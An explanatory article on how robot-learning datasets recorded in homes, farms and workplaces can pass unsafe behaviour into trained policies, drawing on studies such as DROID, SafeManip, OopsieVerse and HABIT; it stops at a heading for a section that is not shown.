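# Safety of training robots on data recorded in homes, farms and workplaces

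## How do recordings from homes and workplaces become a robot's training data?

Robot learning means training a robot's control program on examples instead of writing its movements out by hand. The trained program, called a policy, turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot movements. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, used as an example for the policy to copy. An episode is the full recording of one attempt at a task. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements.

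Language models could learn from text that people had already put online. GPT-3, for instance, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of it. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that robotics has no equivalent public stock of recordings. Laboratories and companies therefore make their own, increasingly in kitchens, shops and workshops that no researcher controls.

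One technical reason to record in homes and workplaces is that policies that work in one room tend to fail in the next. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what helps, including a large set of experiments by Lin and colleagues from 2025. In those experiments, success in unfamiliar surroundings rose with the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same environment stopped helping after about 50. Training on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 environments gave roughly 90% success in new places with new objects. Recording in another kitchen is therefore more useful than spending another week in the same one. But each new kitchen also brings in a household's belongings and habits, and possibly a bystander, meaning anyone near the robot or in the recording who is neither operating the robot nor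 the customer who agreed to it.

### What the policy copies

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, in which a model, called the policy, learns to output the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. The training program gives the model the robot's state and the camera images from one moment of a recording, and the model predicts the next actions. The program then compares the prediction with what the demonstrator did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference.

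The notation that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, use for their own VLA makes this exact. In a standard form, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T^{(i)}-1} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(A_t^{(i)} \mid \ell^{(i)}, o_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, i indexes them, T⁽ⁱ⁾ is the length of episode i, and t is a time step within it. The instruction is ℓ, and oₜ is what the cameras record at step t. Aₜ is the "chunk" of consecutive actions that the demonstrator took from that step onwards. Each action is a short list of numbers for how the hand moves and how far the gripper opens. The policy is π, and π(A | ℓ, o) is the probability it gives to chunk A given instruction ℓ and images o. The logarithm drops steeply as the probability shrinks, so a small L means that the policy gives the demonstrators' movements high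 probability throughout the data. Liu and colleagues train this way in their first stage, after converting movements into discrete symbols. In a second stage, they use a different loss to train a smaller network to turn random noise into the demonstrated chunk.

The policy assigns probabilities to possible actions because people do the same job in different ways. If one demonstrator reaches round the left of a glass and another round the right, a robot that followed the average of their paths would hit the glass.

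The formula does not account for consequences. It treats a demonstrator's reach across a lit hob as a right answer, just as it does a careful reach, so training makes the careless reach more likely wherever the images look similar. Only experiments can show how often a trained robot then repeats it. The formula also assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that oₜ contains everything the decision requires. In a home, that will sometimes be false. If the demonstrator slows down because a child has come in behind the camera, the recording contains the slow movement but not its cause, and the policy cannot connect the two.

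### Four ways to record a task

In **teleoperation**, a person steers the robot, in the room or remotely, while a computer records its sensor readings and movements. The data fit the robot because it made the movements itself. For this reason, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, places such recordings at the top of its pyramid. It also calls them the most expensive kind, since every hour takes a robot, an operator and a reset of the scene.

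A typical log holds images and the positions of the joints and the gripper. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of robot datasets omit touch, and about 12,000 of its own roughly 310,000 episodes include it. According to Potter, operators often cannot feel what the robot is holding. An operator can therefore miss a grip that is much too hard, and the log can lack any direct reading of it. Ye and colleagues warn that a task can count as a success even when the gripper slips or squeezes the object too hard. The cameras point at the workspace, so the images mostly leave out the rest of the room and usually leave out the operator.

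**Handheld grippers.** A person does the task with a handheld gripper, without needing a robot present. Most groups build on a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection* (Velamoor, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recording becomes a training example. The operator holds a gripper in each hand and presses a button, and each device stores video from a wrist camera and readings from a laser scanner and a motion sensor. A server then discards episodes in which the two devices' clocks differ by more than 5 milliseconds, reconstructs each gripper's path through space, and calculates the jaw opening from printed tags on the fingers. It aligns these measurements with the video frames. Each step of the finished episode contains two wrist images, 14 numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the two hands, and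 a written instruction.

A robot can learn at least a simple task from mostly handheld recordings. Velamoor and colleagues fine-tuned an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) on a mixture of 95% handheld and 5% teleoperated data. The robot then put six oranges into a bowl in nine out of ten trials, even though the handheld recordings came from a different place with different lighting. The study tested only one task, with one training run per mixture.

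Since no robot took part, the recording has no joint positions and doesn't show how the motors would respond. Ye and colleagues list the difficulty of checking a movement without running it on a robot as a weakness of the method. Many devices also lack force sensors. The person holding the grippers is always present. The wrist cameras follow the hands, though Velamoor and colleagues chose an ultrawide lens to capture the surroundings too.

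**Egocentric video** comes from a camera worn by a person and shows their hands at work. It takes the least equipment. Contributors to HubEgo-100K wear a phone on the head while they do their own jobs, and the phone records video and motion readings. *EgoLive* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, covers home service and retail work in a similar way with a purpose-built headset.

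*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that human video lacks robot joint states, gripper signals, touch, and any feedback from a robot carrying out the action. In the formula, the video supplies oₜ but not Aₜ. Developers can estimate hand positions from the images and map them onto a robot, or train on the video first and add robot recordings afterwards. Much raw footage is useless for training. *Ego Guidance* (2026) started with 3,976 hours of Ego4D, an older collection of daily-life video, and kept the 975 hours that had a steady camera and a visible hand. Amirian and colleagues report that adding the raw clips made the robot perform worse than training on robot data alone, while adding the selected clips made it perform better. The differences were only a percentage point or two.

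In footage from a head-mounted camera, the wearer's hands often hide the point of contact, and most of the wearer's body is out of frame. But the camera turns with the head, so it also records whoever the wearer looks at. Over a quarter of the hours in HubEgo-100K show people practising trades in homes, some of which belong to their clients. Before releasing the footage, Amirian and colleagues removed the sound and cut detected children, other people's faces and private text.

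**Deployment data** is what a robot records while doing its job for a customer. It includes the robot's failures and any interventions, when a person takes control to prevent or correct an error. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), a robot took inventory in a library for two weeks, and the images it gathered were used to improve the AI model behind it. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) presents a system that, without human labelling, splits each working episode into skills and keeps every skill that succeeded, even if the episode failed.

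The log records only what the robot's sensors pick up, so in most cases it again lacks touch and anything behind the camera. The policy already controlling the robot affects which situations arise, and Ye and colleagues caution that training on a policy's own runs can reinforce its existing biases. The people present also differ, since they are customers, staff and passers-by who haven't come to make a recording, and there may be no operator on site.

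### DROID

DROID, a public dataset from 2024, is the best-known attempt to collect teleoperation data outside the laboratory. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) put identical robot arms on wheeled desks at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. Over 12 months, 50 collectors recorded 76,000 successful episodes, about 350 hours in total, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. A scene is a single workspace, so the sink and the refrigerator in one kitchen count as two scenes.

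The collector began each session by wheeling the robot to a new spot, preferably one with plenty of objects and some clutter. They set up two cameras on tripods in addition to the one on the robot's wrist, calibrated them, and entered every task the place allowed into the software. Before each episode, the software picked one of these tasks at random so that collectors couldn't stick to the easy ones. It occasionally asked for a change, such as nudging the desk, moving a camera, altering the lights, or adding and removing objects. After at most 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of interaction, the collector moved on. The protocol was partly meant to prevent common mistakes, including "teleoperator in camera view", where the person controlling the robot appeared in the recording.

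Each episode contains three stereo video streams and the positions and velocities of the arm and gripper, but no force or touch data. It also includes the name of the building and an identifier for the collector.

After each attempt, the collector marked whether the robot had completed the task. This success label does not record how the robot did it, so an arm that puts the cup in the sink after knocking over a glass can earn the same mark as one that does it without knocking anything over. A safety label would mark whether an episode broke a stated safety rule, and at which step, but the published list of DROID's contents includes no such label. Khazatsky and colleagues released the roughly 16,000 attempts marked "not successful" with the rest, but left them out of the headline count and their own training runs. Those failures could be valuable to anyone studying accidents, although the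 label does not distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones.

Crowd workers on the labelling platform tasq.ai wrote the instructions last, up to three for each episode. So a policy trained on DROID links one person's movements to the words of another person, who was never in the room and had to infer the purpose from the footage.

Across six tasks, mixing DROID into the training data raised success by 22 percentage points over the next best method in familiar conditions and by 17 points in altered ones, with ten trials per task, setting and method. Khazatsky and colleagues also compared two subsets of 7,362 episodes each, one from 20 scenes and one drawn from the whole dataset. The more varied subset did better when conditions changed, which suggests that the gain did not come from volume alone. In 2026, the *Ego Guidance* team trained on about 38,000 of DROID's successful episodes after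 dropping those without motion or without valid instructions and actions, criteria that do not concern danger.

### From hundreds of hours to hundreds of thousands

Some newer collections are much larger than DROID, which has 350 hours. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduced ABC-130K, a teleoperated collection with 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours from two-armed robots. Collections made with handheld grippers can be larger still, because people can record at a new site without bringing a robot. Ye and colleagues list one such collection, AIRoA-0, at 16,151 hours.

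Collections of video from people at work are larger still. HubEgo-100K has 10,124 hours so far from 12,227 contributors, half of whom recorded less than about 21 minutes, and its makers plan to reach 100,000 hours. Egocentric-100K, released by the company Build AI in 2025, already has 100,405 hours of video of manual labour. Its description doesn't include the number of workers, but the stated average of about seven hours per worker would imply about 14,000.

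Ye and colleagues list a far larger video collection, HumanNet, which combines 967,000 hours of first-person and third-person footage of people. The robotics company Generalist AI reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that its collection held 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It gave a figure of half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April that much of the training drew on human activity captured with wearable devices.

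To train RDT2, Liu and colleagues built about 100 handheld grippers and used them to record some 10,000 hours of data in more than 100 homes. In private homes, paid crowd workers received one of over 50 broad tasks and carried it out with whatever objects they found there. The recordings include more than 1,000 different objects. One task was to wipe household surfaces with a damp cloth for 20 minutes, at varied speeds and angles. For this task, the worker also had to prepare all the objects beforehand and retry any failed attempts.

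Other recordings came from showrooms, mock-up apartments, restrooms and nursing homes, and the team ran a separate facility with 50 workstations and a pool of 3,000 objects. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the dataset in the main text as "captured entirely in the wild". They do not say how the hours divide among these places, so readers cannot tell how much of RDT2's training data comes from ordinary lived-in homes.

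### What "uncontrolled" means

A recording is uncontrolled to the extent that the collector does not choose the objects, the layout or who walks in. Plenty of data described as "in the wild" or "domestic" is still controlled, often because trained staff recorded it in scenes they had prepared. RoboMIND 2.0 includes living rooms, bedrooms and children's rooms, but Hou and colleagues recorded it in what they call a "unified and standardized experimental environment" to keep variation between places from adding noise. According to *OSCAR* (2026), which draws on many of these datasets, AgiBot World stages its tasks in five types of setting, while EPIC-Kitchens shows unscripted cooking in 45 real home kitchens.

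| Collection | Method | Hours | Who or what set the scene | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Egocentric video | 100 | Participants cooking in their own kitchens | Amirian and colleagues |
| DROID | Teleoperation | 350 | Real buildings; lab members chose the spot and could add or remove objects | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | Teleoperation | Over 1,000 | Standardised experimental environment | Hou and colleagues |
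| AgiBot World Beta | Teleoperation | 2,976 | Staged tasks in home, shop, factory, restaurant and office settings | Ye and colleagues; *OSCAR* |
| RDT2 | Handheld grippers | About 10,000 | Private homes with broad instructions, plus mock-ups and a facility | Liu and colleagues |
| HubEgo-100K | Egocentric video | 10,124 | Contributors' own work, with a named but unscripted task | Amirian and colleagues |

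DROID was recorded under partly controlled conditions. The kitchens and offices were real, but the collectors belonged to the research groups, are listed among the paper's authors, and decided where to put the robot. HubEgo-100K was filmed with much less control. Before release, however, software removed many of the moments when someone else came into view, so other people appear less often in the published dataset than they did in the workplaces.

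Recording in prepared scenes puts no residents or visitors at risk because none are present, but the recordings also omit hazards such as a pet underfoot or a colleague reaching past. Uncontrolled scenes include these hazards, but recording there puts the people present at risk.

A recording can involve people in several roles, and one person can have more than one. The operator steers the robot, holds the grippers or wears the camera. The resident lives in the home and may also be the operator, as when someone films their own chores. The worker is doing their job in the recorded place, with or without a camera on. The visitor is anyone who comes by, such as a customer, a guest or a neighbour's child. Residents, workers and visitors are all bystanders unless they are operating the robot or are the customer who agreed to it. The annotator sees the place only on a screen, and writes the instruction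 or marks where one action ends and the next begins. Software now does part of the annotation. Liu and colleagues used both people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the RDT2 recordings, and a vision-language model wrote the descriptions of all 72,754 episodes in HubEgo-100K.

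## How does unsafe behaviour get into the data, and from there into the robot?

A robot can move dangerously because a demonstrator did. It can also copy a safe movement for the wrong reason, or make a mistake that no demonstrator made. Behaviour cloning does not guard against any of these failures because, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes, it does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot runs. Most measurements of these failures come from simulators, where software can log every contact, whereas the log from a real kitchen may not show that a glass cracked.

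### Operators who rush or cannot feel

Suppose an operator is putting away shopping, and a wine bottle stands where the cereal goes. Moving the cereal box carefully round the bottle takes time. Shoving the box past the bottle usually works, and the episode gets the same success label.

Human demonstrations do contain such lapses. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) audited the demonstrations for two widely used sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa365's kitchen tasks and LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Software checked each recording against rules such as keeping a stable grip, and a person confirmed all 81 violations it found. In the kitchen recordings, 0.73% of the checks failed, because operators "do clip fixtures and set objects down hard". This low rate is a poor guide to homes, because the audited recordings were all successes and operators have little reason to be careful with simulated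 crockery.

Working carefully also takes time. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), software guardrails helped operators steer a robot carrying tomatoes. After two rounds of ten episodes each, the guardrails for the carrying phase still needed changes because tomatoes spilled or the job became too slow. An operator under pressure to produce episodes has to make the same trade-off between care and speed by hand.

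Even a careful operator who can't feel the contact may press far too hard when wiping a worktop. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) came close to a controlled test of the consequences of this missing feedback. Its simulator gives each object a health score of 100 and lowers it when force, heat or liquid exceeds the object's limit. Operators recorded five household tasks, including lifting an egg and pouring water near sensitive objects. They saw only video for half of the demonstrations, as in ordinary teleoperation, and video with live health bars for the rest. The bars showed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind the furniture.

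The team then trained policies on different selections of these recordings and tested them on two of the tasks with a real arm, running ten trials per task for each policy. The policy trained on the video-only demonstrations behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, for example by toppling fragile objects or spilling water on a laptop. A policy trained only on episodes in which no object's health fell below 95 behaved unsafely in 15%. The two policies completed the tasks about equally often (70% and 75%).

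That is 15 unsafe trials out of 20 against 3 out of 20, a gap too large to put down to chance. But the second policy's training set also drew on the health-bar demonstrations, so the two sets differed in more than the removal of bad episodes. The robots also received object positions instead of camera images, and the paper gives the number of demonstrations as 90 in one place and 450 in another. Despite these problems, the result is good evidence that unsafe demonstrations make a robot unsafe.

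Video delay during remote operation can teach a robot to brake late. Say the video reaches the operator a quarter of a second late and the arm moves at 40 centimetres per second. If a child's hand appears, the arm travels 10 centimetres before the operator sees it. The log pairs each image with the movement the arm made at that moment, although the operator was responding to an older image. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy those pairs, so the policy would brake late even if it had no delay of its own. A developer who knows the delay can realign the images and movements before training.

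### Human habits, hidden hazards and bad contributors

Egocentric video contains habits that are safe only for a human hand. A person taking a glass from a crowded cupboard may let the back of the hand brush the other glasses. This is safe because skin is soft and the person feels the contact and eases off. A rigid gripper following the same path can knock the glasses over, especially if it is wider than the hand. The video shows where the hand went but not how lightly it touched. This risk is an inference from what the video lacks, and experiments are needed to measure how often trained robots make the mistake.

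Operators also know things the camera does not show. An operator who switched off a hob two minutes ago will steer the arm around it because it is still hot, while others will move the arm over a cold hob that looks the same. The policy cannot determine from the images when the detour matters.

Describing the hazard in the instruction did not make successful runs safer in *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four policies set up for the type of arm used in DROID, in 97 simulated scenes that each offered an unsafe way to succeed. In one scene, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. With plain instructions, 71% of the successful runs broke the scene's safety rule. When the instruction named the hazard and the precaution, the success rate fell from 34% to 22%, and 73% of the successes were still unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) likewise found violations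 under every form of instruction it tried. Perhaps the policies had seen few examples in which a warning changed the movement, especially in datasets like DROID, where people wrote the instructions after the movements were recorded.

When an operator refuses to do a job, no demonstration is recorded, so the job is missing from the data. This may help explain a result in *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which gave thirteen policies hazardous instructions to see whether they would stay still. Ten model families moved every time. The test counts almost any movement as unsafe, so it shows that policies rarely decline a task but provides much less evidence about how often harm would follow.

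Collections with thousands of paid contributors will include careless people and could include malicious ones. A careless contributor might clear a chopping board but leave the knife hanging over the edge of the counter each time. The task is complete, and the episode would pass a check for steady video and visible hands. Malice is harder to deal with because it need not look like random error. A malicious contributor can be consistent, and behaviour cloning learns consistent patterns best.

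### The right action for the wrong reason

Even a perfectly safe demonstration can produce a dangerous policy if the policy learns the wrong cue for a correct action, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other has the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's behaviour almost perfectly. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The second network has to use pedestrians as its cue instead, and it drives well.

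At time t the policy receives a state Xᵗ with many components, only some of which cause the demonstrator's action Aᵗ. The rest can still be correlated with Aᵗ, because the previous state and action influence all the components. Training fits p(Aᵗ | Xᵗ), the action that goes with a given state in the recordings. A robot that acts for itself needs p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the action the demonstrator would take if someone set the state by hand. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make a driver brake, but nobody does that in the recordings, so the two quantities look the same during training.

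Extra information can make a policy perform worse even as its test scores improve. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in a video game. A policy given the car's past path as an extra input predicted held-back recordings better than one without it, but when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but they found the same pattern in simpler games when they added the previous action to the image. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general symptom as low error on recordings and poor performance once the policy is in control. A developer who checks a policy only against held-back recordings won't see the fault.

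Homes are full of such false cues. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl. A more dangerous case might be a home where the stair gate is open whenever the toddler is around. Operators slow the robot down because of the toddler, but the policy learns to slow down when the gate is open. It may then fail to slow down when the toddler is in the kitchen and the gate is shut.

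The most common false cue may be the robot's own last movement. Most movements in a recording continue the one before, so a policy that sees its recent history can score well by repeating its last movement. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A robot running such a policy would tend to keep moving if a hand entered its path.

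de Haan and colleagues' own remedy trains one network to act on many different subsets of the cues, then finds the right subset by asking an expert or by letting the candidates act and seeing which do well. The second option is fine in a game. Near a toddler, a trial of the wrong cue could itself be the accident. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) takes up the same problem for robots, modelling which parts of an observation affect the policy's action.

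### How 0.3% becomes 30%

Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 episodes. In 1,000 of them a person is within reach of the arm, and in 300 of those the arm passes too close. Over the whole dataset the rate of close passes is 0.3%, which looks like a good safety record. But a policy learns what to do in the situation it sees, and the 99,000 episodes with nobody near contain no examples of how to pass a person. The figure that matters is

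$$P(\text{too close} \mid \text{person within reach}) = \frac{300}{1{,}000} = 30\%$$

and the reassuring one is this figure multiplied by how rarely people appear: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The training loss for behaviour cloning is lowest when the policy gives each movement the same share it has in the data for that situation. A policy that copies faithfully will therefore pass too close in 30% of encounters. In a home where someone comes within reach 20 times a day, that means six close passes a day.

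Real policies don't copy the data this faithfully. A policy that fails to notice the person would act as if the room were empty. A policy that learned little from the encounters, because they made up only 1% of its training, might do the same. Either could do worse than 30%.

Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to real measurements, dividing violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. In the RoboCasa365 kitchens, the rule against collisions applied between 8 and 19 times per episode, and the rule about letting go of objects safely only about twice. Collisions were therefore the most frequent violation, but the two risks were comparable per occasion.

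### Mistakes nobody demonstrated

Trained robots are much less safe than the people who demonstrate tasks for them. Huang and colleagues found that 0.73% of safety checks failed in human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, compared with 6.6%, about nine times as many, when trained policies did the same tasks. On LIBERO the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%. Part of the gap exists because the human recordings were all successes, while the policies' runs included failures, which were riskier. Even so, copying can't account for most of the policies' violations, because copying alone would make a robot about as safe as its demonstrators. A policy's small errors also take it into positions that no demonstrator recorded, where its next movement has less basis in the data.

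Policies with high task success rates also behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies, most of them trained purely by imitation, on unchanged LIBERO and RoboCasa365 tasks. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO runs, but 18% to 28% of those policies' runs were unsafe. In RoboCasa365's kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a safety rule.

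Some of these violations are minor, since even moving an object not involved in the task by more than 5 millimetres counts as one. But in about two in five of the unsafe successes on LIBERO, the arm hit itself or a violation reached the benchmark's threshold for severe, usually double the limit. Excess forces typically lasted for a single control step, a small fraction of a second, so a person checking the video could easily miss them. The tasks themselves also account for some of the violations, and in one kitchen task every successful run of every policy broke a rule.

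Those scenes contained no people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes simulated human hands, and its policies learned from unusually clean data. For each task, a person marked only a few key positions, such as where to grasp an object and where to put it down. Planning software then calculated a path that touched no obstacle, and people screened the results. This produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of 40 tasks. The team trained eight VLAs on them and tested the policies on 60 physical tasks at three levels of difficulty. Any broken safety rule ended the trial and counted as a failure.

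In the hardest hand-avoidance tests, the arm had to work around a hand that held an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar posture. The best policy overall, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 51.3% of trials and collided in 10.0%. The planning software, which was given the exact position of everything, succeeded in 87.0% with no collisions, so avoiding the hand was usually possible. When trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of trials, which is only about four more collisions in roughly 150 trials. Most of π0.5's failures involved no collision. Across the benchmark, policies often hesitated until time ran out or went for the wrong object.

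Cui and colleagues show that a policy can hit a simulated hand even when no demonstrator did so in its training data. A real person might step back or move into the arm's path. The researchers did not train matching policies on ordinary demonstrations, so it is unclear from their results how much the clean data helped.

### Do many demonstrators cancel out each other's errors?

One person's random slip hardly matters among thousands of recordings, but averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose demonstrator i misses the ideal path by b + εᵢ, where b is the shared error and εᵢ is that person's own random error, with a typical size σ. The average of n independent demonstrators then misses by b, give or take σ/√n. If hands wobble by 2 centimetres, the average over 100 people wobbles by 2 millimetres, but b does not shrink. For example, operators who all lack a sense of touch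 may all press too hard, and recruiting more of them won't reduce that error.

Many policies pick one of the demonstrated paths instead of averaging them. In the example with 300 close passes in 1,000 encounters, a policy that samples from what it learned will pass too close 30% of the time. A policy that always picks the most common movement would never pass too close, because the demonstrators kept their distance in 70% of encounters. If they had passed too close in 60% of encounters, that policy would do so every time.

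Averaging also works only if several people have recorded much the same situation. DROID's collectors kept moving to new scenes, so the only recordings from a given kitchen may show one person's habits. Encounters with people are even rarer in the data, so there are fewer careful examples to outweigh a careless one.

The experiments give the objection limited support. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all their demonstrations, half of which operators had recorded with the health bars on. The policy wiped the countertop in every trial but avoided damage in only 35%, so the safer half of the data did not offset the other half. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one VLA, GR00T N1.5, that differed in their training data. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per occasion stayed at about 5%. The types of violation did change, as the most successful version dropped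 objects less often but was more likely to miss the intended container.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared six learning methods on eight tasks and found that results depended on the quality of the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) warns that methods that assume all demonstrators are equally good may copy the weaknesses of the poorer ones. Its own method uses the record of who made each demonstration to estimate each person's skill in each situation. The resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained only on high-quality demonstrations.

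Such estimates can be very accurate in simulation. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested its method on a simulated walking robot, using 5,000 samples from each of two demonstrators. Their true skill levels were 0.100 and 0.900, and the method estimated 0.101 and 0.899. Skill is harder to estimate in home collections, where many contributors record only briefly. Skill at a task is also different from safety. A fast, expert operator who habitually brushes past people could get a high score and extra weight in training.

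### Tracing an unsafe act to its demonstrations

It would be useful to know which recordings made a robot knock over a glass, but few studies appear to trace an unsafe act to particular demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues established a link between whole sets of recordings and the policies trained on them.

A suitable tool does exist. An influence function estimates how a policy's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without the cost of training again. *TUCO* (2026), which uses the method to select simulated demonstrations, gives it as

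$$\Psi(\hat z, z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta_0)^{\top}\, H_0^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_0)$$

Here z is the training example, ℓ is its loss, and θ₀ is the vector of the trained policy's parameters. The function f measures the behaviour of interest on a test case ẑ. The first term describes how the parameters affect the behaviour, and the last describes how the example affects the parameters. H₀ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. If Ψ is positive, giving the example more weight increases f.

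*CUPID* (2025) applies this idea to robot demonstrations, with f standing for success at the task. An investigator could instead set f to the probability the policy gave to the movement that hit the glass, then rank the demonstrations by how much each one raised it. The ranking would be approximate, because the formula describes only small changes and large policies require further approximations. *CUPID*, for example, compresses the calculation to 4,000 dimensions and uses a single trained policy, though the paper notes that several would probably be more accurate. The investigator would also need the policy's parameters and the original recordings, which for a commercial robot may be available only inside the company that built it.

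## What does a robot learn about people if people are kept out of the recordings?

When a robot hits someone, it may be impossible to trace the act to a demonstration, because nobody was near the robot in any of its training recordings. Developers have good reasons to record in empty rooms: it protects people's privacy, keeps them out of the arm's reach and gives cleaner data. DROID's protocol treated an operator in camera view as a mistake. If the operator always stands next to the bin, a policy could learn to head for the operator instead of the bin, which would be another case of causal confusion.

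Keeping people out of the recordings removes cues that should change the robot's behaviour. If none of the recorded moments includes a person, the behaviour cloning loss is the same whether the policy would stop for a person, swerve or carry on.

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABIT* that DROID, AgiBot World and several other large collections share the assumption that the robot is the only one acting in the workspace. Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Humanoid Everyday* about recordings from humanoid robots, and some of their own roughly 10,300 episodes include people.

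A policy may act as if nobody were there. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes tests of VLAs on a rigid arm and a soft one while people moved freely around the scene. The people had "zero influence" as long as they didn't cover or interrupt the workspace. The paper describes this as robustness, which is accurate for finishing the task. But a robot that doesn't respond to someone beside the table may also fail to respond when they reach across it, and this result doesn't cover that case.

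### Recording with a person at the table

The company Config and the Korean university KAIST built the HABIT dataset to fill this gap. It contains 10,563 episodes of 60 tasks, or about 164 hours. In every episode, an operator steers two robot arms with virtual-reality hand controllers while a second person, here called the partner, works at the same table.

The partner has one of three roles, with 20 tasks for each. A Collaborator does a job together with the robot, for example by lifting objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. A Coworker does a separate part of the work in the same space, such as sorting bottles while the robot sorts cans into neighbouring bins. A Supervisor directs the robot, usually by pointing, for instance at the container where the bread should go.

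Song and colleagues first gave the two people only a general instruction, such as to clean the shelf together, and found that the pair divided the work differently each time. The researchers then wrote out the order of steps for each task. But an operator who knows what comes next can start before the partner acts, and the recording would then show the operator's movement without its cause. So the operator had to wait until the partner had visibly acted, and the two could not use any signal that the cameras would miss.

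The operator also had to pull the arms back decisively if the robot was about to hit the partner or something the partner was holding. Partners varied their speed from episode to episode. In the pointing tasks used for the experiments, they also waited anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds before pointing, so that the policy couldn't learn to start as soon as it received the instruction.

To test whether this helps, Song and colleagues trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on each of six tasks. For the four tasks that a robot can do alone, they also recorded a matched "robot-only" set with the same operator and room but no partner. Each training set had about 200 episodes, and the number of training steps was the same. The team then ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training set, with a person at the table. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished every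 step in the right order without touching the person or anything they held.

| Task | Partner's role | Success of π0.5 trained on HABIT | Compared with robot-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table Serving | Collaborator | 95% | Not possible without a partner |
| Shelf Cleaning | Collaborator | 45% | Not possible without a partner |
| Waste Sorting | Coworker | 65% | Higher, one of the two largest gains |
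| Box Packaging | Coworker | 85% | Higher, one of the two largest gains |
| Food Storage | Supervisor | 70% | Higher |
| Donut Serving | Supervisor | 95% | About the same |

GR00T N1.6 succeeded less often overall but showed the same pattern. Donut Serving gained little because the written instruction already stated which donut to take, such as "the third from the left", so the robot did not need the gesture.

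In the two Coworker tasks, the typical failure was a collision with the partner, and both models collided less after training on HABIT. Song and colleagues also used videos of the HABIT-trained policies to count every encounter in which the partner's arm entered the space where the robot was working. π0.5 drew back in all 92 encounters. GR00T N1.6 drew back in 102 of 110, so it hit the partner about 7% of the time. Song and colleagues did not publish a matching count for the robot-only policies.

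If the encounters count as independent, 92 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, a home with 20 encounters a day would have a collision about every other day. The same person also played the partner in all the standard trials, and the published protocol does not mention hiding from that person which policy was in control. Someone who expects the robot to pull back may reach in differently.

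The robot-only policies had never seen a person in an image, so some of their failures may come from unfamiliar images rather than from not having learned to yield. Robots also collide with things other than people. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unmodified π0.5 avoided collisions only 23.1% of the time in a simulated obstacle test. Even so, the comparison in HABIT is the closest thing to a controlled experiment, with real robots and real people, on the effect of keeping people out of the recordings, and its result was consistent across two models.

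### Pausing and retreating

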